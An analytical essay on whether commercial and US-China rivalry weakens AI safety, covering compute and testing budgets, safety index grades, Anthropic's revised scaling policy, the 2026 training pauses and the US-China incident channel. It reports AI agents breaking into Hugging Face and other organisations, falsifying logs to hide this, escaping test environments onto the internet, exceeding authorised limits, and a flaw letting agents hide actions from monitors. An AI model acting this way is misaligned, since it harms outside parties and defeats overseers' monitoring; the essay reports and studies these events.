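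Computing power would be a better measure because developers never have enough of it, but they rarely reveal how they divide it. OpenAI made an exception in July 2023, when it promised a new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Even if OpenAI had kept this promise, the team's share would have shrunk quickly as the company's total grew. If the total tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the total by 2026. Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a complaint about products rather than competition with China. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

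Testing time is a direct measure of how long a company delays a release for safety. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Two years later, the Financial Times reported that people testing OpenAI's newer models sometimes had only days, and its sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, which may explain some of the change. But one tester told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, and running tests faster doesn't help find problems that nobody has thought to look for.

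The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade developers in its AI Safety Index. The table shows the overall grades from the first three editions.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D |
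| Alibaba | Not graded | Not graded | D− |

Most grades rose, which doesn't look like a race to the bottom. But the institute changed its indicators between editions, which probably explains more of Zhipu's move from D to F and back within a year than any change at the company. The index also rewards companies for publishing their policies. The institute acknowledges that publishing them is less customary in China, where companies are subject to binding rules and rely less on voluntary commitments. In both 2025 editions, no company scored above D for its plans to keep human-level or superhuman AI under control.

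Some governments publish budgets for their safety bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year. Congress allowed its American counterpart up to $10 million for fiscal 2024. China's AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of existing institutes and doesn't appear to publish a budget. These figures are therefore not comparable, and they exclude safety work that other agencies pay for.

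Budget figures don't show how the American institute's duties have changed. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety", and told it to assess foreign AI systems as well as American ones. That September, the centre reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those using American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. National rivalry was a good reason to pay for this test, but such tests do little to make American models safer.

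### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a developer weakening a safety promise because of competition. In the first version, from September 2023, the company promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would now delay development only if it thought there was a significant risk of catastrophe and it had a significant lead over its competitors.

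Anthropic's main reason, given in the introduction to the policy, is that if one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The company gave other reasons when it announced the change: tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the American government had become less willing to regulate, and a company could hardly meet the strictest security requirements alone.

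The policy also adds commitments to publish a roadmap of Anthropic's safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. These may well give the public more information than the old policy did, but reporting a danger does less to reduce it than a pause would.

The argument has some force, because a pause by one of several closely matched developers might delay the most capable models by only a few weeks. *Racing to the Precipice* makes much the same argument, that a developer with a small lead can't be safe without risking that lead. But the new condition will rarely be met. First place typically changes after about seven weeks, so Anthropic is unlikely to have a significant lead for long. Anthropic also decides for itself which leads count as "significant".

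Competitors had already adopted similar conditions. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could relax some safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than that competitor. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its precautions would protect society only if the other relevant developers took similar ones. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used its clause so far, but developers can now see from the three documents that their own carelessness could give competitors an excuse to relax safeguards.

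Commercial rivalry explains these changes best. All three companies referred to other developers in general, and their closest competitors were American. National rivalry probably mattered indirectly in Anthropic's case, since federal officials often cited China when they opposed new rules. A law binding every American developer would have removed much of Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise.

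### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

Six months after Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped part of their work. The table includes a cancelled model release as well as the pauses in training and testing.

| Case | Trigger | What the company stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July | Training aimed at deployment, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second |
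| Anthropic, August | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | A research model got onto the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | The public release planned for October | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

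VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models took part in the July break-in and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. OpenAI responded by pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). This is one of the few cases where outsiders know that a developer moved resources to safety, though they don't know how much it moved.

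In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI used the pause in training that followed to test its defences by telling teams of AI agents to try to break out of their closed environments. According to the company's statement, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company says it found no escape route that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them. It then repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training.

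The repairs may not have been complete. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

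The time OpenAI lost is the easiest loss to estimate. Its two pauses lasted about 25 days in all, or half the time a leading model typically stays in first place. This overstates the loss, because OpenAI stopped only some of its training in August and could use the September pause for security research. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the September pause, while OpenAI was trying to raise money from investors. A company that cared only about staying ahead would have looked for a way to keep training.

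OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for autumn, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had a newer model on sale seven weeks later, so it lost weeks of sales but kept its place among the leaders. This is the only one of these cases in which a company acted on tests of a product before releasing it. The other cases came after models had already escaped the environments meant to contain them.

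Incidents explain the pauses better than rivalry or regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic competed just as hard in June as in August, and no law required them to pause. Fear of lawsuits and new rules may also have contributed, since companies whose software breaks into other people's computers can expect both. Competition could plausibly have contributed to the incidents if engineers were working too fast to check their test environments, although slow organisations make configuration errors too.

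The pauses are consistent with Anthropic's new policy. Stopping a dangerous training environment for a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development until safety research catches up, which could take years. A company can be willing to pause briefly and still refuse to halt development alone.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step, admitting evaluators. Sam Altman agreed that developers should slow down and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

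Evaluators can do useful work, as the METR and Redwood review at OpenAI showed. Admitting them is also the easiest of the three steps for a company, because it doesn't require delaying any models. But their findings may not reach the public, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.

Coordinating the pace of progress is harder. No company wants to slow down alone, so Amodei suggested that companies do it together. But American competition law makes it risky for competitors to agree to hold back products. The government could give them permission or set the pace itself. Trump did neither, and the White House accord covers controls and audits but not the pace of development.

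Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with Amodei, implying on 15 September that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. On this view, companies don't need to coordinate if each delays a product when it finds something wrong. That works reasonably well for faults that appear in testing and mostly hurt the company's own customers. It would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it were running inside an evaluation. It also doesn't address Anthropic's worry that careful companies will lose ground to careless ones.

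Each company's place in the race only partly explains these positions. Anthropic had one of the strongest models and was preparing to list its shares, so a general slowdown might have protected its position. But Musk's company was months behind and Meta was also behind, yet Musk agreed with Amodei and Zuckerberg didn't. The timing of Amodei's essay probably had more to do with the summer's incidents, since it came six weeks after Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations.

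Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released flagship models two months later, in November, with little sign of a slowdown. A company can release one model while slowing its training of the next, so these releases don't prove that nothing changed. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has shown that it slowed down at all because of the essay.

### More rules in China, and of what kind

Chinese developers face more binding national rules than American developers do. Since August 2023, a company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public has generally had to pass a security assessment and register its service or algorithm. Regulators had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

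A technical standard from February 2024 requires the company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment, covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The first group of risks concerns content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination and breaches of privacy. None of the 31 is about a model escaping human control, so a chatbot could pass and still be dangerous in the way OpenAI's agents were.

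Regulators softened these rules before they took effect because they wanted Chinese companies to be able to compete. The companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT, and many would have struggled to meet the terms of the April 2023 draft, which required them to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final version, published in July, required only effective measures to improve the data's quality, and it exempted research and development that doesn't provide a service to the public. As a result, the rules don't cover models that a company uses only in its own research, much as in the EU.

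Since then, the Chinese government has mostly added rules. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks. Rules on chatbots that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable some of their custom agents because of the rules. China depends on both companies to compete with America, but the government was still willing to make them withdraw products.

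China deals with catastrophic risks mainly through voluntary guidance. A national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The first version warned that future AI might seek power and escape human control. The second covered loss of control, help with making weapons, and the misuse of open-weight models in more detail. It also proposed grading risks by what a system is used for, how capable it is and how widely people use it, but it did not set a level of risk at which a developer has to stop.

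In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed commitments to set up safety teams and test their models for dangerous behaviour. At a summit in Seoul earlier that year, Zhipu had joined Western developers in promising to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but it missed the deadline. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a more detailed framework in July 2025, with "red lines" that a developer should never cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. The framework resembles the American companies' policies and, like them, depends on developers judging their own models.

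China's wish to lead in AI has not stopped it from making more rules, though it has made some of them milder. The strictest rules mostly protect social order and the party's control of information, which the government would want even without a foreign rival. The case for regulating catastrophic risks is less established. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open models are hard to recall if a serious danger appears later, whatever rules the government adopts.

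National rivalry is easier to see in China's diplomacy. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan to win the race, and offered Shanghai as the headquarters. The proposal combines safety with help for poorer countries that want to use AI. That could win China influence over international standards, but it could also give a say to many governments that had none. China presents the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, a position a foreign ministry spokesman repeated when a reporter asked whether talks with Washington were enough, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

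### The US-China dialogue

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not cover chip export controls. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US and Chinese officials had also discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but agreed on nothing specific.

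Trump and Xi approved the alert channel at their summit a few days later and agreed to continue the talks. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the next session would be held by November, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would qualify, or what each side would have to tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

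Experts who spoke to VOA differed on which incidents would call for an alert. Paul Triolo would expect one if an AI agent broke into websites in either country. Kyle Chan would expect one only for something more serious, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face, an American company, would probably meet Triolo's standard but might not meet Chan's.

Triolo also pointed out that each government first needs a way to learn about incidents from its own companies. Under California's SB 53, large developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and they report to the state rather than the federal government. An official in Washington might therefore first learn about an attack from the Chinese government. Even a prompt warning fails if the other government doesn't take the call. China's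 defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (United Daily News, 2026) reports that both sides had confirmed a session for the 27th, apparently of November. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), published in Caixin on 24 November, covers what the two governments should discuss next and suggests what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government seems to have announced a result since.

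Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not start major military actions on its own. The Chinese foreign ministry spoke more generally about keeping AI under human control and named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Nobody has yet set out in writing how far, if at all, it goes beyond Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

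Trump also said that he and Xi both wanted AI regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. On the same day, he told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "globalist regulation". The two statements are compatible if he wants national rules but not international ones. But The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. This is the most direct evidence that national rivalry is holding back safety rules, because the president himself gave America's lead as his reason.

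Bessent made a similar argument after Shenzhen, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. He saw no conflict between this and the military agreement, and there may not be one, because two countries can compete to build the best model while agreeing that neither side's model may launch a missile. An agreement to delay their best models seems harder to reach.

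The summer's incidents gave both governments a reason to set up a channel, and VOA cites the Hugging Face attack as an example of the risk. Keeping trade relations calm is probably just as important to them, since Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who led the first session, are also the chief trade negotiators. The link to trade has helped the dialogue start quickly, but it could also end the talks. Days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, and the trade truce expires in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

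Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations can support. He argued that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. Bessent was more hopeful before Shenzhen and expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Either government could do that without giving up chips or training time, and both would benefit if the other's models became less likely to escape. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
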